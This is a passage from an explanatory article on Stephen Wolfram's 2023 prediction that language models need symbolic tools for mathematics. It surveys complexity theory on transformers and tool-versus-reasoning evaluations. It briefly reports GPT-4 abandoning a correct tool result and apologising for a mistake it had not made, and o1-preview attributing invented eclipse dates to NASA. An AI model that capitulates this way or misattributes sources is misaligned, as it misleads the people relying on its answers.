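# Stephen Wolfram's 2023 prediction that language models would need symbolic tools for mathematics

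## What Wolfram predicted in early 2023, and why

In January and February 2023, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram published two essays about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released at the end of November 2022. He argued that a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, could not calculate reliably or work out nontrivial mathematics on its own, and that a bigger model would have the same limit. He proposed connecting the model to a program that follows exact rules, and recommended Wolfram|Alpha, which belongs to his own company. He restated the argument in 2026, after LLMs had changed a great deal.

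Wolfram has a doctorate in theoretical physics and founded Wolfram Research in 1987. The company sells Mathematica, a program for technical computing, and develops the Wolfram Language, which lets users represent formulas, cities, molecules or images as symbols and compute with them. Wolfram|Alpha, launched in 2009, answers plain-English questions by turning them into Wolfram Language code and running it on data that the company's staff have curated. Wolfram therefore had a commercial interest in his conclusion. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, but it is a reason to ask separately whether an LLM needs an outside program at all and whether that program has to be Wolfram's.

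### ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23

An LLM is a neural network trained to continue text, one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word, such as "pre" or "ing". The network is made of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights until the network's continuations resemble text that people have written. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into numbers and sends them through the layers once, which is called a forward pass. The result is a probability for every possible next token. The computer picks one, adds it to the text and runs another pass on the longer text.

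An LLM can also write intermediate steps before its answer, which is called written reasoning or chain of thought. A reasoning model is an LLM that has learned to write long reasoning before it answers, usually through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results). No company offered a reasoning model in early 2023. A symbolic tool is a program outside the network that carries out exact rules, such as Wolfram Language, a Python interpreter or a proof checker. Work is tool-free if the model produces it without code execution, search or any other outside program, so written reasoning of any length counts as tool-free.

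ChatGPT had no external tools that winter. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free research preview, built on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, and warned that it sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list an update for better factual accuracy on January 9, 2023, the day Wolfram published his first essay, and another on January 30 for "improved factuality and mathematical capabilities". His two essays therefore describe slightly different systems.

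### The examples of January 2023

Wolfram, in *Wolfram|Alpha as the Way to Bring Computational Knowledge Superpowers to ChatGPT*, put a series of questions to ChatGPT and checked the replies against Wolfram|Alpha. He began with the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, which is about 6,300 miles. ChatGPT gave a convincing answer that was wrong by hundreds of miles. (Wolfram|Alpha was not perfectly consistent either: a reader noticed that the essay showed both 6,313 and 6,296 for the same distance.)

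ChatGPT then failed on 3⁷³, which is the 35-digit number 67,585,198,634,817,523,235,520,443,624,317,923. It failed on the circumference of an ellipse with half axes of 3 and 12. That circumference is about 51.47, and since no elementary formula gives it exactly, a computer has to evaluate a special integral numerically. It also failed on a homework problem, the integral of x² cos 2x. Symbolab, an online calculator, gives the right answer:

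½x² sin 2x + ½x cos 2x − ¼ sin 2x + C

ChatGPT offered a different formula and, when Wolfram asked for an explanation, produced one with the sort of mistakes that a confused student makes.

Some of the failures involved hardly any arithmetic. Wolfram asked ChatGPT which planetary moons are larger than Mercury, which is 4,879 kilometers across. There are two, Jupiter's Ganymede (5,268 kilometers) and Saturn's Titan (5,150 kilometers), but ChatGPT gave a muddled reply and reached the wrong conclusion. It also misranked the largest countries of Central America, even though it could state their sizes, and invented livestock figures for Turkey while citing a real source.

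Wolfram's explanation was that such questions need "an actual computational algorithm". A network that had read the Chicago–Tokyo distance somewhere could repeat it. A network that had read many other distances could generalize from them, but only roughly, and each new pair of cities has its own exact answer. The usual method treats the earth as a sphere of radius R and takes the latitudes φ₁ and φ₂ and the difference in longitude Δλ. The distance d then follows from

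cos(d/R) = sin φ₁ sin φ₂ + cos φ₁ cos φ₂ cos Δλ

Wolfram|Alpha stores the coordinates and runs this kind of calculation. Wolfram showed by hand how ChatGPT could benefit from it. He sent the question to Wolfram|Alpha and pasted the result into the conversation, and ChatGPT corrected its answer. For the text about Turkish livestock, he first had ChatGPT list the facts to check, then looked them up and had it rewrite the text using them.

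The examples are weak evidence because ChatGPT chooses its tokens partly at random, and Wolfram showed individual replies rather than error rates over many attempts. One reader who tried the January 9 version reported that it now ranked the countries correctly and named Ganymede and Titan, though it added Neptune's moon Triton, which is much smaller than Mercury. Another reader asked for the price of a car that costs ten times as much as a computer, which costs ten times as much as a $50 book. ChatGPT answered $500. When the reader added a request to think step by step, it wrote out both multiplications and reached $5,000. This is one anecdote, but it suggests a way to improve the answers without a larger network or an outside tool.

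### The argument of February 2023

One chatbot's failures cannot establish a limit on LLMs in general. Wolfram's case for a general limit relied on a theoretical argument, which he had only sketched in January. *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?*, published on February 14, 2023, sets out the argument within a long introduction to neural networks. Later that year, his company's publishing house issued the January and February essays as a book with the same title.

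Wolfram's argument begins with computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to carry out every step. Many processes have shortcuts. For example, the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 = 500,500 gives the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 without adding them one by one. Other processes seem to have no shortcut. Wolfram's best-known candidate is rule 30, a program that acts on a row of black and white cells. Each cell's next color depends on its current color and those of its two neighbors. The rule fits on one line, but the pattern soon looks random, and finding row one million generally requires computing the rows before it.

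In the March essay *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, Wolfram (2023) derives the absence of shortcuts from what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. It holds that almost any system whose behavior is not obviously simple can perform computations as sophisticated as those of any other system, including brains and computers. An observer trying to work out what such a system will do before the system does it therefore has no computational advantage over it. Wolfram explicitly extends the point to AI in *Can AI Solve Science?*. The principle is a broad hypothesis, not a theorem, so the argument based on it is also unproven.

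A network learns by finding regularities in its examples and compressing them into its weights. An irreducible process contains only limited regularities for training to extract. Memorizing the answers soon fails because the number of cases grows too fast. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, for instance, while ChatGPT had 175 billion weights by Wolfram's account. He concluded that there is "an ultimate tradeoff between capability and trainability". The more freely a system computes, the more irreducible its behavior becomes and the harder it is to train. He added that engineers could build a small computer into the network, but training could not change how that computer worked, and it would amount to a tool.

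Wolfram thought ChatGPT was an extreme case because its network is feed-forward. In one forward pass, numbers move through the layers in one direction, with about 400 layers on the longest path, and each unit computes once. An ordinary program can repeat a step until some condition holds, as a person doing long division keeps going until the digits run out. A forward pass has no such loop, so it goes through the same layers for a hard question as for an easy one.

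Irreducibility and the missing loop are separate limits, and Wolfram's examples mostly illustrate the missing loop. Computing 3⁷³ is not an irreducible process, since six squarings take 3 to 3⁶⁴, and multiplying by 3⁸ and by 3 gives the answer. The distance to Tokyo takes a line of trigonometry. Wolfram|Alpha can't shorten an irreducible process any more than an LLM can, and Wolfram acknowledges this when he writes that such processes remain "fundamentally hard for computers". A conventional program has the advantage only because it carries out the steps quickly and without mistakes. The prediction therefore depends on whether an LLM can carry out many exact steps in a row.

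### The parentheses experiment

Wolfram tested a small version of that question. He used a toy language made up only of opening and closing parentheses, with the single rule that they must balance. A person can check a sequence by keeping a running count, adding one for each opening parenthesis and subtracting one for each closing one. The sequence is balanced if the count never falls below zero and ends at zero.

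Wolfram trained transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on correct sequences of parentheses. A transformer is a stack of attention blocks, groups of layers that combine information from different positions in the text. With one block, the network learned little. With two blocks, against 96 in ChatGPT, it seemed to stop improving after about 10 million examples, and further examples made the results worse. The trained network had about 400,000 weights. Given a sequence that was already balanced, it assigned a 15% probability to a closing parenthesis, which no correct sequence could contain at that point. When Wolfram asked it to complete longer and longer runs of opening parentheses, it did well up to a certain length and then began to fail.

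Wolfram thought the network was "too computationally shallow" for tasks that require explicit counting, and he noted that ChatGPT itself had trouble with long sequences. He therefore predicted that ChatGPT could learn syllogisms of the "all fishes are blue" kind, because they follow verbal patterns common in its training text, but would fail at more sophisticated formal logic for the same reasons it failed at matching parentheses.

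The experiment shows what goes wrong when a shallow network has to count in a single pass, but it is weaker evidence about larger networks, because Wolfram reported results only for networks with one and two blocks. Unlike ChatGPT, the network also could not write down a running count before choosing the next symbol, because its vocabulary contained only two parentheses and an end marker.

Wolfram's February essay says that ChatGPT's network always feeds data forward, "never looping except by virtue of generating new tokens". Each new pass takes in the tokens that earlier passes produced. He called this an outer feedback loop and noted that every iteration is visible in the text. In his March essay, he suspected that "in some formal sense" ChatGPT, or an enlarged version of it, could perform any computation by writing out the successive states of a Turing machine (an idealized computer that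 reads and writes symbols on a tape). The text would be enormously long, and he thought that in practice ChatGPT did almost nothing but "quite shallow" computation. Formal results on written reasoning directly address his suspicion. His remark about practice described a chatbot that had not been trained to reason at length.

### Four claims

The essays contain several predictions, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

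Wolfram claimed that LLMs alone are unreliable at precise calculation. In January, he wrote that ChatGPT, without really understanding the mathematics, could not "reliably get the right answer". Two months later, announcing a ChatGPT plugin in *ChatGPT Gets Its "Wolfram Superpowers"!*, Wolfram (2023) made the stronger claim that an LLM cannot "be expected to do actual nontrivial computations". A few correct answers prove little against the January claim, which is about how often the model errs. Wolfram didn't specify what error rate would count as unreliable. He did say that machine learning typically works perhaps 95% of the time, with the last 5% out of reach, and that it isn't the right method for anything that has to be perfect, "much as humans aren't either".

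The scaling claim is that making the network bigger will not remove that limit. In January, Wolfram rejected the idea that a big enough network could do absolutely anything, writing, "But it won't work that way." A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that GPT models already solved sums that were not in their training data, so they must have learned some algorithms, and that a larger model might memorize the coordinates of every city and learn the distance formula too. The reader granted that this might not be the most efficient or reliable method. In February, Wolfram conceded that with a big enough network "you might be able to do whatever humans can readily do". The claim is only about size, so it does not cover a model of the same size that has learned to write more steps before it answers. Wolfram thought it unclear how to put loops inside the network and still train it efficiently,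 but he did not rule it out.

Wolfram claimed that LLMs alone cannot work out nontrivial mathematics. He counted such mathematics among the things that formal processes can settle but that are not "readily accessible to immediate human thinking". He wrote that a neural network would not manage them unless it used an ordinary computational system as a tool. The claim depends on what counts as a tool, because mathematicians proved hard theorems for centuries without computers, using pencil and paper and a great deal of time. If pencil and paper are a tool in Wolfram's sense, an LLM's written reasoning is arguably one too, and the claim covers only what a network can do without writing out its reasoning. If they are not, a single difficult proof by an LLM without tools would refute the claim. Wolfram's phrase "an 'ordinary' computational system" favors the second, stronger reading, since few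 people would describe pencil and paper that way.

The tool claim is that the remedy is a symbolic tool, and that Wolfram's products are the ones for the role. He called Wolfram|Alpha and Wolfram Language "uniquely suitable" because, like LLMs, they deal with things in the world and not only with abstract quantities. He expected ChatGPT to send Wolfram|Alpha questions in plain English at first and to write Wolfram Language itself in time. If LLMs came to depend on Python instead, only the first part of the claim would hold. In January, one of the first readers to comment asked about proof assistants, which are programs that check a mathematical proof line by line.

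Wolfram attached no date or probability to any of these claims and proposed no test for them. Much of what he wrote is in the present tense and concerns the ChatGPT of that winter, which got his questions wrong. But he also appealed to "fundamental facts about computation", which would apply to every later LLM. Whether he was right depends on whether he is judged on that ChatGPT or on all LLMs, and on whether an LLM that writes out pages of working before it answers still counts as an LLM alone.

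## What theory says a language model can compute by writing out its steps

Wolfram's point about missing loops concerns what a network can compute in one forward pass. Computer scientists have used formal proofs to study that question and what changes when a transformer reads back the tokens it has written. The proofs largely support Wolfram on the single pass, including his claim that a bigger network would not help. They also show that writing out steps removes the limit in principle, which weakens his argument that exact calculation needs an outside tool.

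### A single forward pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that certain circuits of simple logic gates can solve. Each gate turns its inputs into a yes or a no, for example a yes if most of its inputs are yes. The number of gates can grow with the length of the input, but no faster than some fixed power of that length. The depth of the circuit, meaning the longest chain of gates between input and answer, has to stay the same, so a longer input can get more parallel work but no more sequential steps.

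A transformer fits this description because it has a fixed number of layers. The most demanding operation within a layer is averaging numbers from every position in the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that a few levels of majority gates can do this. Stacking layers makes the circuit deeper, but its depth still doesn't depend on the length of the text.

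The proof assumes that the numbers inside the network have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is roughly enough to record a position in the text. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits. Real networks use a fixed number of bits, often 16 or 32. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that fixed precision confines a single pass to a smaller class, AC⁰, which has no majority gates. In one pass, such a network can't count indefinitely or tell whether a long enough string of zeros and ones has an odd number of ones. It also can't match parentheses beyond some length, because that problem is outside AC⁰ too. Wolfram's toy networks did fail at matching parentheses beyond a certain length, though networks that small may have failed for other reasons.

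TC⁰ still contains a good deal of arithmetic, including multiplication and division of long numbers, so the theorem does not explain why ChatGPT got 3⁷³ wrong. Solving systems of linear equations is probably outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a single pass cannot do this accurately at every size unless every problem in P can be solved with a tiny, logarithmic amount of memory. (P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.) Few complexity theorists expect so little memory to be enough, but nobody has ruled it out. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether TC⁰ equals P as an open question. The AI proofs that Aaronson described that November in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) settled several old problems in complexity theory,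 but not this one.

The theorem is good support for Wolfram's scaling claim as applied to a single pass. A network with wider layers is still in TC⁰, and so is one with more layers, because its depth is still fixed. Companies can train transformers on a massive scale because the hardware processes many positions at once, but the same design keeps each pass shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal called this a "parallelism tradeoff". Their paper appeared seven months before Wolfram described his own tradeoff between capability and trainability.

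The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so a large network might still handle every case of practical interest in one pass. It also does not apply to a model that takes its own earlier output as input, which is how ChatGPT produces text.

### Power grows with the number of tokens

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) dropped the second restriction by letting the transformer write intermediate tokens before its answer. How much more it can compute depends on how many tokens it writes. The table combines their results with those from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, for networks with about log n bits of precision.

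| Tokens written, for an input of n tokens | Example for n = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Anything a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that needs much more than n² |
| A fixed power of n, such as n² | About 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |
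| No limit | No limit | Anything that a computer can compute |

Writing out a few tokens doesn't expand what a transformer can compute, because a circuit can try every possible text in parallel. Ten tokens that are each 0 or 1 allow only 1,024 texts, but a thousand allow about 10³⁰¹, which is far too many to try, and the transformer has to work through the steps in order.

The proof for longer texts shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, one token per step. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbol it has just written and the direction it moves on the tape. For the next step, the transformer adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position on the tape, then reads the symbol from the most recent token that recorded a write there. The text is much shorter than Wolfram imagined because the model writes only the changes at each step, not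 the full state of the machine.

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method, using fixed precision. They proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute, because each token can hold the output of one gate. The transformer reads each written token back in at its first layer, so it can use its full depth to compute the next gate. The content of the tokens therefore matters. In an earlier experiment they cite, a model that wrote dots instead of its working did no better than one that answered directly.

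These proofs describe idealized networks. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers between layers, and attention that gives equal weight to every position it selects and none to the rest. Real transformers use a function called softmax, which spreads attention more smoothly. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2026 that softmax transformers with unlimited written steps can simulate any Turing machine.

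The loop can also run inside the network, a possibility Wolfram had not ruled out. Some experimental transformers pass their data through the same layers several times before producing a token. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped networks can carry out any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, in the same number of rounds.

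The calculations in Wolfram's January essay can be done in polynomial time. Checking a formal proof line by line also takes polynomial time, so an LLM could in principle do it by writing out its steps, without a proof checker. But there is no known polynomial-time method for finding proofs in general on an ordinary computer.

The written reasoning also has a minimum length for some problems. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that an ordinary computer needs only about (n + t)² steps to imitate a transformer that reads an input of n tokens and writes t tokens. A calculation that needs a trillion steps therefore needs on the order of a million tokens, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Bavandpour and colleagues (2025) worked out the minimum number of written steps for a range of algorithmic problems, again for an idealized form of attention.

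### Writing out 3⁷³

The power that ChatGPT got wrong in January 2023 shows what written steps look like. Since 73 = 64 + 8 + 1, the six squarings and two further multiplications are:

- 3² = 9
- 3⁴ = 9² = 81
- 3⁸ = 81² = 6,561
- 3¹⁶ = 6,561² = 43,046,721
- 3³² = 43,046,721² = 1,853,020,188,851,841
- 3⁶⁴ = (3³²)² = 3,433,683,820,292,512,484,657,849,089,281
- 3⁷² = 3⁶⁴ × 3⁸ = 22,528,399,544,939,174,411,840,147,874,772,641
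- 3⁷³ = 3⁷² × 3 = 67,585,198,634,817,523,235,520,443,624,317,923

The later lines are too long to compute in one step, but a model can break them down further by long multiplication. The whole calculation then takes 501 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions and carries, and each of these steps is a times-table fact or a small sum.

Answering directly is harder for a model because it has to write the leading digits first, while long multiplication produces the last digits first. The model must therefore do most of the work before it writes anything. The theory does not rule this out for one particular number, but writing out the steps replaces one hard prediction with hundreds of easy ones, without a larger network or an outside program.

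### What irreducibility rules out

An ordinary computer can't skip the steps of an irreducible process either, so Wolfram's argument for a tool works only if an LLM can't carry out those steps itself. That is plausible for a long process and a single forward pass, but the theorems show that it is false in principle for an LLM that writes out its reasoning.

Rule 110 illustrates both cases. Like rule 30, it acts on a row of black and white cells. A cell becomes white if it and its right neighbor are both white, or if it and both its neighbors are black. Otherwise it becomes black. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that the problem is in P and every other problem in P can be translated into it. If a single forward pass could predict rule 110 for rows of every length, every problem in P would belong to a class that most researchers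 believe is much smaller than P. This is a precise but conditional version of Wolfram's claim that there is no shortcut.

Yet because the problem is in P, a transformer that writes enough tokens can solve it. The obvious method is to write each new row after the last, with one token per cell. Each token depends on three earlier tokens, at fixed distances back in the text. A row of 100 cells followed for 100 steps takes 10,000 tokens.

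Much less is known about rule 30, Wolfram's favorite example. *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) offered prizes for answers to three questions about the column of cells below a single black starting cell: whether the column ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in it on average, and whether finding its nth cell always takes at least about n steps of work. The column does not repeat in its first billion cells, but it could still start to repeat later. *Rule 30*, a page from the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project, which is working on the repetition question, listed all three questions as open in October 2026.

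The question about work comes closest to irreducibility, but even a yes would prove less than Wolfram's argument implies. Finding the nth cell by running the rule directly takes about n²/2 cell updates, counting only the cells that can affect the result. A yes would rule out methods that take far fewer than n steps, but not one that takes about n. For the millionth cell, such a method would take about a million steps instead of 500 billion updates. If no faster method exists, Wolfram Language has to do the 500 billion updates too.

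### Training, errors and cost

Wolfram could still fairly reply that the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, while he was asking what a network can learn. Merrill and Sabharwal say that their positive results do not imply that transformers can learn to use intermediate steps well. The limits on a single pass hold for every set of weights, so they apply to trained networks too, but a trained network may not have the abilities that the theorems show are possible with written reasoning.

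Li and colleagues provide some evidence that training can find the right weights for small tasks. They trained small transformers from scratch on problems such as repeated squaring, the main operation in calculating 3⁷³. To keep the numbers short, they kept only the remainder after dividing by a prime below 1,000. Writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in networks with few layers. On another task, combining a series of rearrangements of five objects, networks that didn't write out steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing.

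The training examples with written steps also contained more information, which could have explained the gain. To check, the researchers trained other networks to predict the same intermediate results without reading them back. Those networks did worse on the tasks thought to require many steps in sequence, which suggests that the extra computation matters. But the researchers had designed the correct steps and put them in the training data, so the experiments do not show that a network would discover a method on its own.

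Even a network that has learned the right method can make mistakes. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance of getting k steps right is pᵏ. A calculation of 1,000 steps is correct about 37% of the time at 99.9% accuracy per step, and about 90% of the time at 99.99%. At those accuracies, the 501 digit multiplications in 3⁷³ would all be correct about 61% and 95% of the time, ignoring mistakes in the additions. For at least even odds of completing a million steps correctly, the error rate has to be below about one in 1.4 million. An ordinary program routinely runs that many steps without error, so compounding error is a better argument for a tool than irreducibility is.

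Errors compound like this only if the model never checks its work, and a model that writes out its steps can also write out checks. For example, 3⁵ = 243 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11, so 3⁷³ = (3⁵)¹⁴ × 3³ must leave the same remainder as 27, which is 5. Alternately adding and subtracting the digits of the answer from right to left also gives the remainder, and for the 35 digits above the result is 5, which matches. One wrong digit would always change the remainder, and a random wrong answer would pass only about one time in 11. If similar checks on each step caught nine errors in ten and the model redid those steps correctly, 99.9% accuracy would become about 99.99%, and the success rate over 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 90%. Experiments are needed to find out how accurate real models are on long calculations.

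Even with checking, a language model needs far more computation than an ordinary program to carry out the same steps. By Wolfram's account, ChatGPT performed about 175 billion calculations for every token. At one token per digit multiplication, computing 3⁷³ would take about 88 trillion calculations, while an ordinary program finishes in a tiny fraction of a second. Finding the millionth cell of rule 30's center column at one token per update would take almost 10²³ calculations. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise warn that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. This is a strong reason to give an LLM a tool for long calculations, but any program that runs the steps efficiently and exactly would do, whether or not Wolfram's company makes it.

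## Controlled tests of calculation, with and without tools

Only experiments can show how accurately a trained model calculates. The first useful ones gave models symbolic tools, as Wolfram had proposed, and later ones took the tools away. Both provide evidence mainly about his claims on calculation and tools, and to a lesser extent about his claim on scale.

### The Wolfram plugin

On March 23, 2023, about ten weeks after Wolfram's first essay, OpenAI introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT send requests to outside programs. Wolfram Research was one of twelve outside developers with a plugin at launch, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*. OpenAI also supplied two plugins, a web browser and Code Interpreter, which ran Python code the model wrote. Users chose which outside plugins to switch on. The model then received a description of each one along with the conversation and could call it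 when needed.

Wolfram's plugin had two entry points. One passed plain English to Wolfram|Alpha, which tolerated loose wording and returned text that was added to the model's prompt. The other ran Wolfram Language code and returned text, a formula or a picture. Code could express more complicated requests, but it had to be exactly right. If it produced errors, ChatGPT could rewrite and rerun it, or switch to Wolfram|Alpha. Wolfram found writing instructions for the model "a bit like animal wrangling". One instruction, partly in capitals, prescribed a style for variable names, but ChatGPT sometimes didn't follow it.

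With the plugin, ChatGPT correctly answered four of the January examples: the distance from Chicago to Tokyo, the integral, the Turkish livestock and the moons larger than Mercury. When given a DNA sequence, however, it called Wolfram only after the user told it to. These were again single replies, so they showed that the connection could work but not how often it did.

The plugin lasted about a year. In November 2023, OpenAI launched custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users can adapt to a particular purpose without writing code, and took plugins off the home screen. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier said plugins lacked "product market fit". Users could not start new plugin conversations from March 19, 2024, and could continue existing ones only until April 9, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on OpenAI's forum. Techopedia's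 *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPTs could now do everything plugins did. Wolfram Research replaced its plugin with a custom GPT. OpenAI withdrew all plugins, so the withdrawal is weak evidence about the quality of Wolfram's.

### The same 105 problems in 2023 and 2024

*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins* (Davis and Aaronson, 2023) reports the main independent test of the plugin. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, was a skeptic about LLMs, while Scott Aaronson, then on leave at OpenAI, was more enthusiastic. They gave GPT-4 105 problems of their own, once with each tool. Davis wrote 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, which combine elementary science with tedious calculation, and 53 "Calculation-Free" problems, which need almost no calculation, such as whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan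 can live 100 miles apart (they can). Aaronson wrote 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems about things a person might want to know, such as how much flying time a straight tunnel from New York to Tel Aviv would save.

A year later, Davis gave the same problems to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI had released in September 2024 (Davis, 2024, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems*). The model had no tools. OpenAI (2024) said it could not browse the web or accept files, and that programmers could not connect it to their own functions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT o1 model briefly escapes preview mode* adds that it lacked data analysis, the ChatGPT feature that runs Python.

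| Problem set | Problems | GPT-4 with Wolfram plugin | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical | 32 | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-Free | 53 | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
| Motivated Numerical | 20 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |
| Total | 105 | about 53 | 58 | 90 |

Random guessing would have scored 22.6 on the Calculation-Free set, so neither version of GPT-4 did very well there. Neither tool was clearly better, and each helped GPT-4 solve problems that it missed with the other. This counts against Wolfram's claim that his products were uniquely suited to the role, though the sets were small. Davis and Aaronson were confident that both tools helped, but they ran few tests on GPT-4 without a plugin, so their scores don't measure how much.

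GPT-4 with the Wolfram plugin got 23 of the Arbitrary Numerical problems completely wrong. Davis and Aaronson attributed 16 of these failures to a misunderstanding of the problem or a wrong analysis, which a calculator can't correct. GPT-4 also did a good deal of arithmetic without calling a tool, usually correctly, although it once treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

Davis and Aaronson called other failures, which arose between the model and the tool, "interface" failures. GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha 40 times to find the dates of the Hundred Years' War, which it could give without any tool, and then gave up. On another problem, Wolfram|Alpha returned the correct distance in meters, but the answer had to be in astronomical units. GPT-4 made eight more calls without getting the distance converted, although this only required dividing by about 150 billion.

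A problem about photons shows such a failure in more detail. The photons' energies follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 electronvolts and a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off below zero, and the question asks for the average wavelength. A photon with energy E has wavelength hc/E, where h is Planck's constant and c is the speed of light. If p(E) is the probability density of the energies, the average wavelength is

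∫₀^∞ (hc/E) p(E) dE

Zero energy is 200 standard deviations below the mean, so p(0) is only about 10⁻⁸⁶⁸⁶ times the density at the peak, but it isn't zero. Close to E = 0, the expression inside the integral therefore behaves like a constant divided by E, and the integral is infinite. The problem included a warning that the answer was not physically plausible. Aaronson recounts in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins* that GPT-4 set up the integral correctly and sent it to Wolfram|Alpha, whose output indicated that it did not converge. GPT-4 rejected this correct result, apologized for a mistake it had not made, and tried again several times.

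In their essay *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the plugins a crude version of the hybrid systems they had long recommended. They reported that GPT-4 with either plugin reliably multiplied eight-digit numbers and evaluated definite integrals, but was unreliable at turning a description in words into a calculation. They thought that fixing this might take major innovation. Results were better on routine problems in a test by Tanuj Kumar and Mikhail Kats, who gave 13 introductory problems in vector calculus and electromagnetism to GPT-4 with Code Interpreter. They ran each problem ten times and took the most frequent answer, which was right for all 13.

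These findings support Wolfram on straightforward calculations, for which a tool did make GPT-4 reliable. They also show that a model can have difficulty choosing queries and judging whether the replies make sense. Wolfram's January essay made this difficulty look small because he did both himself, copying questions and answers between the two programs by hand.

The o1-preview results suggest that much of the difficulty lay in the language model. Twelve Calculation-Free problems asked whether three cities, taken in order, run clockwise or counterclockwise on a map. GPT-4 called Wolfram|Alpha on all twelve and got five right, where tossing a coin would average six. o1-preview recalled the cities' coordinates and applied the "shoelace" formula for the signed area of a triangle:

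A = ½ [(x₁y₂ − x₂y₁) + (x₂y₃ − x₃y₂) + (x₃y₁ − x₁y₃)]

Here x is longitude, y is latitude, and a negative area means the points run clockwise. For Caracas, Amarillo and Quebec, at roughly (−66.9, 10.5), (−101.8, 35.2) and (−71.2, 46.8), the formula gives about −580, so the order is clockwise. The arithmetic is easy, and the improvement came from finding a method that fits the question.

Davis ran only three of those twelve problems and assumed the same method would solve the rest, so the observed score on this set is 39 out of 44. Davis also marked the Arbitrary Numerical set a little generously, describing a wrong sign in a pendulum problem and an off-by-one error in a problem about bank accounts but counting neither answer as wrong. Marking both wrong would lower that score from 24 to 22, still more than double either score from 2023.

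Most of o1-preview's errors involved geometry. It treated the earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the moon, for example. But some were of the kinds Wolfram had described. It dropped a factor of π² in a long calculation. When Davis asked how many total lunar eclipses took place between Jules Verne's death and the first moon landing, it attributed to NASA a list of dates that bore no relation to NASA's actual list. It also missed that the answer to the photon problem was infinite, which Wolfram|Alpha had found.

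o1-preview differed from the earlier model in more than tool access, since it was newer and a reasoning model. Davis did not test it with tools, which might have raised its score further. The problems had also been online for a year, so o1-preview may have been trained on them, though Davis doubted that this mattered much. Still, o1-preview without tools outperformed an earlier model with Wolfram's tool, on problems that Davis and Aaronson had chosen partly because they expected the tool to help.

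Another test by Davis is less informative about tools, because the models it tested could run Python within ChatGPT, so none of the scores is clearly tool-free. In *A set of 20 handcrafted problems*, Davis (2025) scored OpenAI's o3 at 68–78%, depending on partial credit, and o4-mini-high at 65%, or about 83% with web search switched on. Davis couldn't explain why web search would help with geometry. All three versions failed a satellite problem from the original 105 because they confused a point above latitude 40° north with a point in the plane of that circle of latitude.

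### Multiplication in one go

Multiplication is a cleaner test of calculation because the question is unambiguous. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small open models on 16,991 products, ranging from one digit by one to three digits by four. The models had no tools and at most ten tokens for the answer, which left no room for written working. The best model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, and the worst, Llama-3.2-3B, got 25.0%. Nearly half of the products were two digits by two, and accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 40% of the two-by-two products right but only 0.8% of the three-by-four ones.

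The errors fit Wolfram's description of a network that generalizes only roughly. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by 1.1% on average, or about 11,000 on a product of a million. In the tens column, 92.7% of its wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit (both odd or both even), compared with about 44% expected if wrong digits were random. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the network tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. The effect was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama and Gemma.

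The difficulty comes partly from how the digits of a product depend on each other. In a product of two four-digit numbers, the thousands digit depends on the sum

a₀b₃ + a₁b₂ + a₂b₁ + a₃b₀

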